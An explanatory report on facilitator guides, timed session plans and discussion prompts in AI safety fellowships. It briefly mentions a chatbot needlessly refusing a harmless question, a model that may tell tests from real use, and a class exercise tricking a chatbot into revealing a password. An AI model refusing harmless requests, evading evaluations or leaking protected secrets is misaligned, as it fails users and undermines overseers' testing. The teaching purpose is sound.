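# Facilitator guides and training sessions in AI safety fellowships

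## What facilitators do and what they are given

AI safety fellowships are part-time courses on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence and what researchers and governments might do about them. Participants read set texts and then meet, usually once a week, in a small group called a cohort, which normally stays together until the course ends. One facilitator runs each cohort's discussions. Facilitators are often students or volunteers and rarely trained teachers, so organisers usually give them a guide to each week's meeting, a list of questions, written advice, a chance to practise, or some mixture of these.

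The word "fellowship" can mislead because elsewhere it tends to mean a funded post. These courses are not jobs, and most participants fit them around study or work. The organisers of EA Virtual Programs, a set of online courses about effective altruism (a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers), stopped using the word in 2021. When a reader asked why, Chua and Abele (2021) replied in *There will now be EA Virtual Programs every month* that people expect a fellowship to be highly selective, intensive and funded, so the term was bad for the movement's reputation. Most university groups have kept it.

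### A typical week

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Introductory fellowship guide to running and planning* describes an eight-week programme in which participants read for 1 to 1.5 hours each week and then meet in discussion groups of four to eight people. AI safety courses tend to require more time. In *AGI Strategy*, the introductory course from BlueDot Impact, the largest provider, participants do three hours of reading and writing and then join about eight others for a two-hour video call. They do this weekly for five weeks, or daily for five days if they have the time.

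Some university groups have dropped homework. MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved* describes one such fellowship, for autumn 2026, in which about ten fellows meet two facilitators over dinner each week for eight weeks. At Harvard, fellows in the student group HAIST alternate between reading and discussion in two-hour meetings. Organisers who favour reading during meetings argue that many participants do not read carefully at home, and that people discuss a text better when everyone has just finished it. The facilitator then has to manage the reading time as well as the discussion.

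In either arrangement, the facilitator, unlike a teacher, leaves most of the explaining to the readings and uses the meeting to get participants to say what they think, defend it to each other and find out what they have not understood. In *Facilitator*, its recruitment notice for group facilitators, BlueDot Impact says it wants people who ask searching questions instead of delivering content, and it counts a preference for lecturing against an applicant.

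In *Guidance on being a facilitator*, the Centre for Effective Altruism similarly says that facilitators should do the reading but need not feel "comfortable teaching the topic". They use the week's key points to steer the conversation and bring it back when it wanders. They also set the group's habits, largely by example. The Centre considers participants' enjoyment and sense of safety as important as the key points.

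*The Future Fund Runs Out* (The Yale Herald, 2024) describes an effective altruism fellowship session that its reporter sat in on. An undergraduate led four fellows in an evening discussion of criticism of effective altruism. He reminded them that the group worked far better when everyone did the readings, then pointed them to an article. The fellows were silent as he opened a guide modelled on other groups' curricula and began asking questions.

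Organisers disagree about how much a facilitator needs to know. The Centre for Effective Altruism believes that someone who has never run a session is very likely to add a lot of value if they are reliable, thoughtful and reflective. BlueDot now pays its facilitators and looks for knowledge well beyond the curriculum. The two recruit for different courses, which may explain some of the difference.

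Leading the discussion is less than half of a facilitator's work. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Why facilitate?*, BlueDot's earlier recruitment page, put the commitment at about five hours a week: two reviewing the curriculum, two in the discussion, and one on other preparation, administration and following up with participants.

### Where the format came from

Student effective altruism groups developed the format before anyone used it for AI safety. Harvard's group dates from 2012 and had some form of fellowship from about that time. In spring 2015 the fellowship drew 67 applications for 24 places, according to Harvard Political Review's *The New Social Movement of our Generation* (2015). The programme later stopped being centrally organised, and in 2018 the group appointed a fellowship chair, Casper, who archived the old materials and wrote new ones. The resulting Arete Fellowship ran for nine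 weeks. Fellows read for about an hour a week, filled in a short form, and talked for an hour over dinner. Of the 45 who started in its first school year, 43 finished.

Casper designed the materials, including a handover document, for other groups to copy. Within a year, groups at MIT, Duke, Stanford and several other universities had adopted them. Casper required only that leaders be generally familiar with effective altruism and willing to learn the curriculum.

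When the pandemic stopped in-person meetings, groups at Stanford and Oxford opened their fellowships to people anywhere in the world. EA Virtual Programs grew out of those online rounds, and Chua and Abele counted 959 participants in the first half of 2021.

The AI safety version began in Cambridge, England, as a repair to a reading group that was not working. The group discussed technical papers and was open to anyone. Newcomers could not follow the discussion and did not come back, while the experienced members kept having to explain the same basic ideas. In November 2020 Richard Ngo, who was working on AI safety in Cambridge, offered to put together a structured curriculum. It became AGI Safety Fundamentals. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can.)

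A pilot ran from January to March 2021 with ten leaders of local AI safety groups, in two cohorts of five. Ngo facilitated one cohort and the researcher Evan Hubinger the other. The organisers wanted to test the curriculum, and they wanted these ten people to be able to facilitate later rounds, so the first preparation for facilitating the course was to spend seven weeks as a participant in it.

For the second round, the lead organiser expected about 50 applications and got more than 250. EA Cambridge, the local effective altruism group, accepted 168 participants and found 28 facilitators, five of whom took two cohorts each. The organisers ranked participants by knowledge of AI safety, machine learning experience and career stage to group people with similar backgrounds. Through July and August 2021, cohorts of about five met online for 90 minutes a week, after about two hours of reading.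 After seven weeks of discussion, participants could do a four-week project. Facilitators got a written guide with general tips and prompts for each week, and could attend a one-hour workshop.

The team behind these rounds founded BlueDot Impact in 2022 to focus on the courses, and said it had spent some months working with teaching experts to make the discussions more engaging. According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, 400 people took part in the first AI safety course of 2022, 3,500 took part across all its courses in 2024, and the total had passed 10,000 by 2026. If all the 2024 participants had been in groups of eight, BlueDot would have needed facilitators for well over 400 groups.

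University groups built their own fellowships from the same material. HAIST uses a version of Ngo's curriculum adapted for reading during meetings. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* describes how organisers at Georgia Tech condensed BlueDot's course into a fellowship and ran 16 cohorts in one year, each with six to eight students who met for ninety minutes a week. Most of the material for Northwestern's *Spring 2025 AI Safety Fellowship* also came from BlueDot.

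### Why preparation became a concern

A new group can copy a reading list in an afternoon, but it has to find its own facilitators. Every cohort needs one, so the number of facilitators limits the size of the course. In 2021, EA Cambridge accepted only as many suitable applicants as its facilitators could take, and it expected to be short of facilitators again in the following round.

EA Virtual Programs had the same difficulty. In January 2021 McCurdy described, in *Group Discussion Facilitator Training Guide*, a training programme for its roughly 100 facilitators. McCurdy's reason for the programme was that a lack of skilled moderators had been holding back large fellowships, and training might produce new moderators quickly. McCurdy also held that people have to learn how to facilitate well, a more demanding view than Casper's two years earlier.

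Five years on, some organisers still report a shortage of facilitators. In *Winter 2026 AI Governance Fellowship*, the AI Safety & Governance student group at Northwestern called experienced facilitators "a real bottleneck" on how many people it could admit, and invited readers who knew the material to come forward. Princeton's effective altruism group had ten facilitators for the 14 cohorts of its online summer programme, so some of them must have run more than one (Bluhm, 2026, *College students, you should run a virtual summer EA intro*). But in 2026 EA Virtual Programs said on its recruitment page, *Facilitating Virtual Programs*, that it was not currently taking on facilitators. It might have had plenty of them, or only fewer participants to place.

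Organisers also worried about quality. In the summer 2021 round, about 120 of the 168 participants (71%) attended at least three quarters of the discussions, but attendance varied between groups, and a few cohorts lost all their participants while others did well. The organisers concluded that they should choose facilitators more carefully and train them better. They suspected that badly matched participants and difficulty rescheduling across time zones also contributed, and they did not try to separate the effects. This explains why they turned to training, but it is weak evidence that poor facilitation caused people to stop attending. The Centre for Effective Altruism warns that a badly run introductory course on effective altruism can also put off people who might otherwise have become interested.

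McCurdy built the 2021 training on a distinction that is useful for sorting everything facilitators receive. Organisers can write some things down, such as tips for common problems. Other things, such as steering a live conversation quickly and tactfully, people learn best by practising with others. The usual kinds of preparation are these:

- A session guide, so that the facilitator knows what a particular week's meeting should cover. Some guides are a page of key points and suggested questions; others are timed plans with a set number of minutes for each activity.
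- A question bank, from which the facilitator can take a prompt, a statement to vote on or a common objection without having to invent one on the spot.
- Written advice on problems that can come up in any week, such as a long silence or a participant who talks too much.
- Mock discussions, in which a trainee runs a short conversation while colleagues play the participants, some of them difficult. A debrief follows.
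- Longer training courses, which leave time to learn some theory and to practise more than once.
- Feedback once the real meetings have begun, so that facilitators can correct their habits and organisers can correct the materials.

Few facilitators get all six. Facilitators in summer 2021 had the guide and an optional one-hour workshop. BlueDot later offered much more. According to AI Safety Fundamentals' recruitment page, new facilitators trained for two weeks before the course began, followed an adaptable step-by-step plan for each meeting, and could get help from BlueDot's staff and each other in a shared Slack channel.

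### What outside groups can take from BlueDot

A student society that starts an AI safety fellowship in 2026 can use BlueDot Impact's materials instead of writing its own. Landes (2026), in *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)*, set out the terms in February. Anyone may use and adapt the reading lists, exercises, sample answers and discussion documents without asking. A group that does so must credit BlueDot, accept the materials without warranty, and market the course under a name of its own. It may advertise a course "based on" BlueDot's curriculum, but may not say that it is running the BlueDot course or issue certificates in BlueDot's name. BlueDot does not own many of the readings it links to, so a group that wants to copy or translate one may need the owner's permission.

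BlueDot also shares its templates and session documents, along with the resources, exercises and session plans from its facilitator training course. According to BlueDot Impact's *Facilitator Training*, the course is meant to teach both the theory and the practical skills for running engaging discussions. But BlueDot tells local groups, "we can't run facilitator training for you". It may give a group with especially promising participants a grant for a venue, snacks or a stipend.

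In February, BlueDot Impact also offered a closer partnership. Someone who had facilitated for BlueDot before, or who knew the field deeply, could propose an official local cohort and receive the normal facilitator's pay if enough local applicants passed BlueDot's own selection. BlueDot has since removed that option from the version of the terms on its blog.

An independent group therefore gets the written preparation materials free but has to organise the practice itself, with whatever experienced people it can find. Some groups have had help from AI Safety Collab (2025), which supports local groups through an eight-week course. For the round that began in August 2025, it offered organisers facilitator training, templates and coordination calls. Groups on its governance track used BlueDot's curriculum.

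## Session guides: key points or a timed plan

A key-points guide leaves the order and timing of a meeting to the facilitator, while a timed session plan sets both in advance. In 2022, BlueDot's discussion plans were a few open-ended prompts. By March 2024, it was giving facilitators a timed plan for every meeting of its AI alignment course, which is about getting AI systems to do what people intend.

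### A key-points guide

*Running Program Sessions* is a 27-page guide for facilitators of an eight-week introductory effective altruism programme. It has no date or publisher's name. Participants do about three hours of reading and exercises each week and then meet for 90 minutes. Five pages of general advice deal with the facilitator's role and what to do before, during and after a meeting. The next twenty pages cover each week in turn.

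Each week's entry begins with its purpose and a list of key points. Discussion questions follow, grouped by theme, and most weeks also have an icebreaker or a group exercise with a suggested length. Most entries include tips, some of which correct or qualify the readings. For example, facilitators learn in week 1 that critics found one reading too favourable to deworming programmes. The tips for week 2 explain the limits of the quality-adjusted life year, which combines length of life and health into one unit for comparing treatments. A volunteer new to the subject could easily miss both points.

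The facilitator draws up a rough timetable beforehand and departs from it whenever something else seems more useful. A sample timetable for 90 minutes has these parts:

- people arrive and chat (5 minutes)
- icebreaker (10 minutes)
- discussion (30 minutes)
- break (5 minutes)
- exercise and further discussion (30 minutes)
- rounding off (10 minutes)

Week 3 is about which beings deserve moral concern, with farmed animals as the main example. Its key points are that past societies have often been wrong about who counts, that there are strong arguments for including animals, and that very large numbers of them suffer on factory farms and could be helped cheaply. Participants should also think about their own values and what those values imply in practice. The meeting has a ten-minute icebreaker, a fifteen-minute exercise in groups of two or three, and fifteen main questions, several with follow-ups.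 The sample timetable would leave about 45 minutes for the questions, or three minutes each, so the facilitator has to choose among them.

The tips for that week describe two opposite ways the meeting can go wrong. In one, the group spends its time on unusual topics, such as wild animal suffering or whether computer programs could have feelings, and the vegans present conclude that effective altruists are out of touch and do not care about farmed animals. In the other, the group talks about little except farmed animals and veganism, in a pushy tone. The meat eaters conclude that they would have to give up meat to belong, and the group never gets to the more speculative ideas.

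The facilitator avoids both by steering towards what interests the group and making sure every topic gets some time. These two instructions can conflict, and the facilitator has to decide on the spot how to balance them. Facilitators can take some attention off individual diets by talking about effective charities and changes to the food system. They should not be the ones to bring up digital minds, and they should remind people that the programme does not exist to convert them to a particular moral view.

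A timed plan could have guaranteed 15 minutes of discussion about farmed animals, but it would have had less effect on the tone, which depends on who attends. To manage the tone, a facilitator needs to know how it can go wrong in each direction and watch for both.

### A timed plan, minute by minute

BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan* (2024) covers a whole alignment course, with an opening meeting for introductions, seven discussion sessions and four project sessions. Discussion sessions last an hour and fifty minutes. The facilitator copies each session's activities from the template into a Google document shared with the whole cohort, so participants can see the plan the facilitator is following. Each activity has instructions, a time limit and usually a table for participants to type in.

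Participants spend two to three hours beforehand on readings and written exercises, and they use their exercise answers in the meeting. Session 2, "What is AI safety?", cannot run as written without this preparation.

**Open questions (0:00–0:15).** Participants spend five minutes typing their questions and uncertainties about the readings, then two minutes reading and commenting on each other's. The whole group discusses the main themes for the remaining eight minutes.

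**Common arguments (0:15–0:50).** Participants spend five minutes voting by gut response on six statements, including that AI capable of transforming society will arrive within fifteen years and that good AIs will protect people from bad ones. The facilitator can add two more from the open questions. Participants then spend ten minutes in pairs finding out where their votes differed and which beliefs explain the difference. One or two people summarise their pair's conversation to start a fifteen-minute discussion in the whole group. Everyone spends the last three minutes writing down one thing they will take away. Teachers call this sequence of thinking alone, talking in pairs and then reporting to the group "think-pair-share".

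**Break (0:50–0:55).** BlueDot suggests that the facilitator read ahead during the break, because the next activity uses breakout rooms (separate video calls for pairs) in an unusual way.

**Case studies (0:55–1:35).** Each participant has researched a case of misalignment before the meeting, where an AI system did something other than what its designers wanted. The facilitator explains the procedure in two minutes, and participants pair up with someone who studied a different case. For seven minutes, one partner teaches their case without notes. The other asks questions until they can explain from memory what the system was supposed to do, what it did, and whether the misalignment was "outer" (the designers specified the wrong goal) or "inner" (the system learned a different goal from the one they specified). Then they swap roles for another seven minutes. The facilitator has to announce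 the swap by messaging all the rooms, without closing them.

When the whole group reconvenes, the facilitator picks two to four people to explain the case they have just learned. The partner who taught each case confirms or corrects the account, and the group briefly discusses it. This takes 21 minutes, or roughly five to ten per case. In a cohort of eight, the whole group doesn't hear at least half the cases. BlueDot calls the activity "teach-swap-explain".

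**Wrap-up (1:35–1:50).** Participants write for five minutes about what they learned, what they plan to do and any feedback, then discuss it together for five minutes.

The minutes add up as follows:

| Part of the meeting | Writing or voting | In pairs | Whole group | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 5 | 0 | 8 | 2 (reading others' questions) |
| Common arguments | 8 | 10 | 15 | 2 (unassigned) |
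| Break | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Case studies | 0 | 14 | 23 | 3 (unassigned) |
| Wrap-up | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 (unassigned) |
| **Total (110 minutes)** | **18** | **24** | **51** | **17** |

Participants probably do more of their talking in pairs, even though the whole group has about twice as many minutes. If eight people shared the time equally, each would speak for 12 minutes in pairs and about six in the whole group. The facilitator has only two minutes set aside for explaining anything, just before the case studies, and uses them to explain the procedure. Moving between activities will take up some of the ten unassigned minutes, since BlueDot's plan for the opening meeting allows a full minute for breakout rooms to close.

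A plan this detailed can include activities that a facilitator would struggle to improvise. In Session 1, the cohort learns that a fictional company will release a very powerful AI system in 24 hours, and has to agree what to do. Partway through, the facilitator reveals a hidden passage in the document, in which North Korea has stolen the system and is making threats. Participants then have to advise world leaders.

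After the course ended, Adam Jones, who developed it at BlueDot, reviewed participants' feedback in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024). Most found the role-play engaging, although some doubted that the scenario was realistic. Participants consistently named teach-swap-explain among their favourite activities, partly because having to teach a case made them prepare. It worked less well when someone had not prepared thoroughly.

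### Why facilitators copy the plan late

BlueDot told its facilitators to copy the activities into their cohort's document just before the meeting. A copy does not change when BlueDot edits the template. Cohorts met on different days, so a facilitator who copied the plan on Monday for a Thursday meeting would miss any correction BlueDot made to a confusing instruction on Tuesday.

Such corrections were frequent. Participants agreed with each other too much in the first run of the voting activities, so Jones tried different statements during the week. He also changed the role-play scenario, and rewrote and reordered an activity in which participants explored the inner workings of a language model. According to BlueDot Impact's *June 2024 alignment course updates* (2024), the next round would also change from week to week in response to feedback. Facilitators who like to prepare early can still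 read the template days ahead if they check for changes before copying it.

Guides can contain old text that no longer fits. The introduction to week 6 of *Running Program Sessions* says the week prepares participants for "upcoming" discussions of existential risk and the long-term future, but those discussions take place in weeks 4 and 5. Presumably someone changed the order of the weeks without updating the sentence. *Week 5*, a timed plan for a 90-minute meeting on testing AI systems, has a similar mistake. A note above the statements for voting says that they concern corporate and international governance, but most of them are about testing. A facilitator who reads the plan beforehand will catch this, and otherwise may have to explain it to the group during the meeting.

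### Structure against freedom

A timed plan leaves the facilitator fewer decisions to make during the meeting, which should help someone who has never run one, but it can also make people hurry. In the survey at the end of BlueDot's March 2024 course, 2% of responses mentioned that the sessions felt rushed. The survey asked an open question about what "wasn't great", so the figure counts only participants who raised the problem unprompted. Jones does not give the number of responses. In response to the complaint, he cut less important parts of activities to leave more time for open discussion. He also reminded facilitators that the timings were guidelines and that they should use their own judgement about when to move on.

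Another 2% complained that the shared document became slow. It grew every week as participants filled in tables and added comments, and the slowness most affected people with weaker computers. One facilitator split it into several documents. Jones considered giving each session its own document but decided the extra complexity would outweigh the benefit. BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment June 2024 retro* reports that the problem returned in the following round, and BlueDot again advised splitting the document if it became unmanageable.

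A couple of people in that round also found the later plans repetitive because they reused the same few structures. BlueDot kept the structures because it believed that think-pair-share and teach-swap-explain taught the material very well, and it did not want to change them just for variety when so few people had complained. Repetition also helps the facilitator, who has to learn each procedure only once.

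Differences in cohort size make a fixed timetable harder to defend. Jones found from recordings and written feedback that participants in small cohorts wanted more whole-group discussion, while those in large cohorts wanted more time in pairs. Speaking time may explain the difference. In Session 2, four people sharing the whole-group discussion would each get about 12 minutes to speak, as much as they get in pairs, but eight people would each get about six. BlueDot changed its training to tell facilitators explicitly that they could adjust activity lengths to suit their cohort.

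For *Alignment participant user interviews*, BlueDot Impact staff asked participants in the June 2024 course what made discussions engaging. Participants appreciated facilitators who let a good discussion run over a little and cut a weak one short, without letting the whole meeting overrun by much. They also appreciated quiet time to think and breakout rooms, which the plan already provided. Staff invited people who had dropped out as well, but none replied, so the interviews cover only participants who liked the course enough to finish the discussion sessions and would miss anyone who left because the meetings were too rigid or too loose.

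It is hard to tell whether timed plans improved BlueDot's courses. In March 2024, 74% of participants attended the last discussion session, compared with an estimated 44% on the alignment course a year earlier. But BlueDot had also changed the readings, the exercises and much of its course software in the meantime, so the plans may account for only a small part of the increase.

A good timetable also does not guarantee that participants learn what the organisers most want them to learn. After the June 2024 course, BlueDot Impact judged that Session 2 had met its learning objectives relatively poorly, and that the objectives were not very clear. Some facilitators thought the course did not make its focus on catastrophic risks clear enough, which BlueDot attributed to Session 2 in particular. BlueDot had already improved the session slightly since March. The meeting described above had a time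 limit for almost everything, but BlueDot had not settled clearly enough what people should understand by the end, which anyone writing a key-points guide has to decide first.

The two designs combine easily. *Week 5* gives the facilitator a timetable and a set of aims, but leaves real choices to make within the longest activity. The session begins with ten minutes of welcome, two minutes on what the facilitator will do differently after last week's feedback, and three minutes on what participants should understand by the end. After fifteen minutes of questions about the reading, the group spends half an hour voting on statements and discussing the disagreements. There are more statements than the group can cover, so it has to pick the ones that matter most. Participants then spend 25 minutes trying to trick a chatbot into revealing a password and five minutes wrapping up.

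*Running Program Sessions* likewise has short timed activities inside a loose guide. In week 7, participants do a five-minute think-pair-share exercise: they take one minute to write down how many people they think died of malaria in 2000, two minutes to agree on an estimate with a neighbour, and two more to discuss the answer.

A new student group may choose between key points and a timed plan based on how much work the guide takes to write. Jones (2024) reports in *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that building the curriculum, including readings, exercises and activity plans, took more time than any other manual task on BlueDot's March 2024 course. AI tools helped only a little at the time. About 80% of the activity plans they produced were useless, though some of the bad ones prompted better ideas. Current models would probably do better, but someone still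 has to try the activities on real people. Adapting a timed plan that BlueDot has already tested takes much less work than writing one.

### How BlueDot's documents have changed

BlueDot's March 2024 template was out of date within months, and its first page refers readers to the June version. BlueDot has since made its materials easier to get and changed some of what happens before and after the meeting.

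*Running versions of our courses*, an earlier version of BlueDot Impact's terms for outside groups, offered "session plan documents", but BlueDot had not yet uploaded all of them and groups had to ask for the missing ones. The 2026 terms link to them directly, under the name "discussion docs".

Chris, a facilitator on the biosecurity course, has described on BlueDot Impact's blog how he uses the newer documents. Each session has its own tab, which makes it easier to find the right place in a long document. Built-in timers run during the activities, and he sometimes changes them when a discussion is going well. There is still a reflection box at the end, where he pastes a link to an anonymous feedback form.

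The start of the meeting has changed more. In March 2024 participants spent the first five minutes typing their questions. Chris encourages them to use the days before the meeting to fill in the sections on what they learned and what they still want to know, so that it can begin with people commenting on what others have written. This saves a few minutes of meeting time, but the document has to be ready days in advance, which makes BlueDot's old rule about copying at the last moment harder to follow.

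In the 2024 interviews, one participant disliked teach-swap-explain because people sometimes prepared the same case without realising it, or had not researched their case in much depth. To address this, Chris has participants divide up the options at the end of the previous meeting, and he asks anyone who arrives unprepared to reschedule. When he let unprepared people listen silently instead, it disrupted the session and they often came unprepared again. Other facilitators at BlueDot may not do the same.

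Meetings now last two hours, slightly longer than before. On the six-day schedule of BlueDot Impact's current *Technical AI Safety* course, participants have less than a day between meetings, so they cannot fill in the document days ahead.

The subject matter also changes quickly. *Unit 5*, an earlier page of BlueDot Impact's AGI Strategy course, outlines a fourth unit on layers of defence: preventing dangerous AI training, constraining dangerous capabilities and withstanding dangerous actions. In a later outline, the fourth unit covers strategies for the transition to AGI, including the pace of development and objections to the proposed strategies. The first unit now includes a part on responding to a recent incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A group that saved the earlier discussion documents would need new ones to match the current readings.

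### When participants read during the meeting

Groups that have dropped homework cannot use BlueDot's plans without changing them. The Brown AI Safety Team's policy fellowship, for example, assigns no work outside its two-hour meetings, which consist of about one hour of reading and one hour of discussion. That leaves about 60 minutes for activities that BlueDot spreads over 110.

In Session 2, for example, an organiser would have to cut teach-swap-explain and the break, because the open questions (15 minutes), the voting activity (35) and the timed parts of the wrap-up (10) already fill the hour. To keep teach-swap-explain instead of the voting, the organiser could use part of the reading hour to give half the group one case and half another. Participants would then teach each other what they had just read, so nobody could come to the activity unprepared.

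*AI, AGI, AI Safety* is a plan that two facilitators, Lawrence and Ida, published for the first meeting of their student AI safety programme. They based the programme roughly on AI Safety Fundamentals, as BlueDot's AI courses were then called. It has eight weekly two-hour meetings and requires no preparation. The first meeting starts with 20 minutes for introductions, an outline of the programme, expectations and a short survey. The group then spends half an hour on what AI can do and what intelligence is, alternating between short readings and discussion. The next half hour is for *The Superintelligent Will*, a paper about what goals a highly intelligent machine might have. After that, the group watches a five-minute video of AI systems failing and holds an untimed debate.

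The timed items up to this point add up to 85 minutes. A further part on catastrophic risks, marked "if time permits", adds 50 minutes of reading and discussion and brings the total to 135 minutes, so the group could never finish everything in two hours. This is a sensible way to plan when nobody knows how fast people will read, because the facilitator can drop the last part without losing anything essential if the readings run long, and a quick group still has plenty to do.

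A facilitator in this format also needs to know how long each text takes. Harvard's group, AISST, gives exact page ranges and reading times for several texts in its policy fellowship syllabus. It allows ten minutes for five pages of one paper, ten for three pages of another, and twenty for an essay. Organisers who plan to read together could do the same, since fast readers will have to wait for slow readers to catch up if the instruction is only "read the first half".

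Some organisers turn BlueDot's materials into slides. In *I made an AI safety fellowship*, a student organiser describes making a set for each week and using them to guide conversation rather than to lecture. Slides are easier than a shared document for a group in one room, where typing into tables would keep everyone looking at a laptop. Lawrence and Ida asked participants to close their laptops during discussion, except to take notes or look something up. However, a group that uses slides loses the written votes and takeaways that participants in an online meeting can compare and a facilitator can read afterwards.

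### Guides that facilitators do not use

Organisers can supply a guide, but they are rarely in the room to see whether the facilitator follows it. One former participant in a university effective altruism fellowship said their facilitator did not use the guide consistently, if at all. The guide for the last week included prompts for participants to share their plans for exploring different kinds of work, but the group never had that conversation. The facilitator thanked the group after the final session, and the participant never saw him again. The university's effective altruism club was inactive that semester, so the participant had nobody else to ask about what to do next.

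The former participant guessed, based on little more than their own experience, that this was fairly common at universities without an established group. If the advice about next steps is only in the facilitator's guide, which participants never see, a facilitator who ignores the guide deprives the whole cohort of that advice without their knowing. The former participant suggested putting clear next steps into the last week's materials for everyone, as some alternative versions of the curriculum already did.

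BlueDot's shared document offers some protection against this because participants can see the activities and the empty tables. They will notice if the facilitator skips half of them, and can carry on themselves if the facilitator loses track. But in the 2024 interviews, BlueDot Impact heard of sessions where facilitators and participants did not follow the instructions. These tended to be the less active sessions, with participants who hesitated to answer and had little contact between meetings. Ignoring the plan may have made the sessions less active, or the facilitators may have given up on the plan because the group was already quiet.

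## Question banks and the wording of prompts

How well a meeting goes depends a lot on what the facilitator asks, whether the meeting follows a list of key points or a timetable. Organisers therefore supply a question bank, usually in the session guide, which tends to hold more questions than one meeting can use.

### What prompts are for

Prompts in published guides mainly check participants' understanding, bring out disagreement, ask participants to apply an idea to a decision, or ask them for a solution. BlueDot Impact's plans for its March 2024 alignment course include all four kinds.

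Session 5 is about looking inside neural networks, the systems behind modern AI, to find out how they work. Participants first write down what they remember from the readings without looking at them. In pairs, they then explain the difference between a "feature" that detects dogs' heads (a pattern the network has learned to recognise) and a "circuit" that includes it (several connected features). This prompt checks understanding and has a right answer. The facilitator then goes round the whole group, asking each person to answer part of a question or add to someone else's answer. BlueDot expected some people to get lost and told facilitators to drop into the breakout rooms to help.

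BlueDot used the voting statements in Session 2 to bring out disagreement. Informed people differ on statements such as "We won't hand over control to systems we don't understand".

In the Session 1 role-play, a company is about to release a very powerful AI system, and participants have to say who could stop the release and explain how they would carry out their plan. This takes them beyond saying that the release would be bad to working out specific actions, such as whom to call. *Running Program Sessions*, the effective altruism guide, offers a quicker way to make an abstract discussion concrete, which is to ask how the idea would affect participants' careers or the value of a particular donation.

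In Session 4, participants propose solutions. One topic is "AI safety via debate", a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, in the hope that people can judge arguments about questions they could not answer alone. A participant summarises the proposal, and then everyone spends four minutes listing ways to make it more reliable, such as letting the judge interrupt with clarifying questions, which is BlueDot's example. Pairs spend the next eight minutes picking their best ideas, working out how to test them, and finally asking when they might fail.

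A single activity can serve several of these purposes in turn. In Session 3, each participant picks a fault in chatbots trained on human feedback (people's judgements of the chatbots' answers). For example, a chatbot might refuse to tell someone where to get coke because it confuses the drink with cocaine. The participant guesses the cause and explains it to a partner. They then work with a new partner to look for a way to reduce the problem, and afterwards try to reproduce one of the faults in a real chatbot. The order matters because people who have misunderstood the cause will propose fixes that could not work.

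### Choosing among them

The simplest method is for organisers to mark the questions they consider more important, as the Centre for Effective Altruism does with bold type. This helps a facilitator who has 45 minutes and fifteen questions, but the organisers choose which questions to mark before they know who will be in the group.

Votes show what this group disagrees about, so the facilitator can look down each column of the table and start with the statement that has split people most. In BlueDot's table, every cell started at "Neutral", so someone who had not voted yet looked the same as someone who was undecided. Asking first helps the facilitator avoid mistaking a row of neutrals for a lack of interest.

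Participants can also supply the questions, as when a facilitator adds two of their open questions to the vote in Session 2. The facilitator has to quickly reword each question as a statement so that people can vote on it. For example, "How would we know if a model was lying?" becomes "We will be able to tell when a model is lying."

Facilitators can also invite open discussion of the readings without prepared prompts. In a comment under *How educational courses help build fields*, the post's writer reported that open discussion was sometimes less valuable, and preferred using a few specific prompts or helping people reach a conclusion on some question. The writer added that the only way to be sure is to try it.

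### What BlueDot noticed about wording

BlueDot ran lead cohorts ahead of the others so that staff could correct the plans. Participants in these cohorts agreed too much on the voting statements. Agreement is a bigger problem for this activity than for most, because two people who voted the same way have little to do when paired. Jones changed the statements, but in July still thought they could be more controversial.

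He doesn't say why people agreed, but they had all applied for a course on AI alignment, so many of them may have arrived with similar concerns. Vague statements add to the problem, because almost anyone on such a course would agree that advanced AI could be dangerous. A statement with a specific date, number or policy is easier to reject. Dates need regular revision, though. Given the progress since March 2024, BlueDot's statement on transformative AI would probably need a much shorter period than fifteen years to make a group disagree.

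Another approach can draw out objections even when everyone agrees. In the plan *AI discussion slideshow*, each participant writes a compelling reason why a statement might be true on one sticky note and a compelling reason why it might be false on another. Nobody has to reveal which they believe, so people can raise objections they don't hold. McCurdy suggests that the facilitator of a group in full agreement ask whether anyone disagrees "or can think of a reason one might disagree", which also lets people raise an objection without presenting it as their own.

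Jones also noticed that asking how participants could improve a proposal seemed more productive than asking only why it might be insufficient, or whether it would be useful. He added better prompts to the session plans as the course went on, along with extra guidance for facilitators.

These are a course developer's observations. Jones does not describe giving similar cohorts different wordings of one question and comparing the discussions. He reviewed recordings of several lead cohorts and comments in the session documents that round. He mentions them in connection with a different finding, about how much time people wanted in breakout rooms, but he probably drew on them here too. Better facilitators may have been the ones who asked for improvements, and Jones thought that the atmosphere a facilitator creates also affected the quality of these discussions. The advice takes no extra effort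 to try, which is a reason to follow it despite fairly weak evidence.

### Rewriting a weak question

Suppose that a group has read about a proposal for outside experts to test AI models before companies release them. A facilitator could word the question in at least four ways:

1. "Would it be useful for outside experts to test models before release?" Most people will say yes, and then there is not much left to discuss.
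2. "Why might these tests not be enough?" Participants can now list problems: the testers may have too little time, or the company may ignore what they find. But nobody has to decide which problem matters most, and a newcomer can easily conclude that the whole idea is hopeless.
3. "How could you improve these tests?" This is the wording Jones preferred. Participants still have to find a weakness, but they also have to choose one and do something about it, which gives the others something to argue with.
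4. "The testers had one week with a new model. They found nothing alarming, but they suspect it could tell a test from real use. What one change would you ask the company to make?" A quiet participant can answer this without having an opinion about testing in general, and two people who propose different changes have to compare them.

The facilitator can follow any answer to the fourth version with two prompts from BlueDot's session on debate: how would you test that idea, and when might it fail?

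Asking how to improve a proposal assumes that it deserves improving. Someone who thinks that testing before release gives companies a false air of safety has no natural way to say so. A whole course of such questions could leave participants with a favourable view of every proposal on the reading list. Adding "or what would you do instead?" to each question solves most of the problem.

Criticism alone can also be productive if people have enough time and something definite to criticise. *Red-teaming fellowships* proposes courses built around finding faults in an argument. In its example, fellows spend four weeks reading and talking about AI governance and autonomous weapons, then two full days scrutinising a report that recommends working for a ban on such weapons. They write up what they find and get feedback from researchers. The post only predicts that this would be more engaging than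 a reading group, but the prediction does not contradict Jones, whose participants had a few minutes for each proposal and no report to write.

### Lists of objections and replies

New facilitators often worry about objections they cannot answer, so organisers give them lists of common objections with suggested replies. In one optional session of the 2021 training that McCurdy organised for EA Virtual Programs, facilitators worked from a shared document of questions and misconceptions about effective altruism, with replies. They voted for the five they had heard most often and practised replying in small groups. Of the 20 people who later said what had been most valuable, nine named the discussions and eight named the document. These figures cover only people who chose to attend the session and fill in the form.

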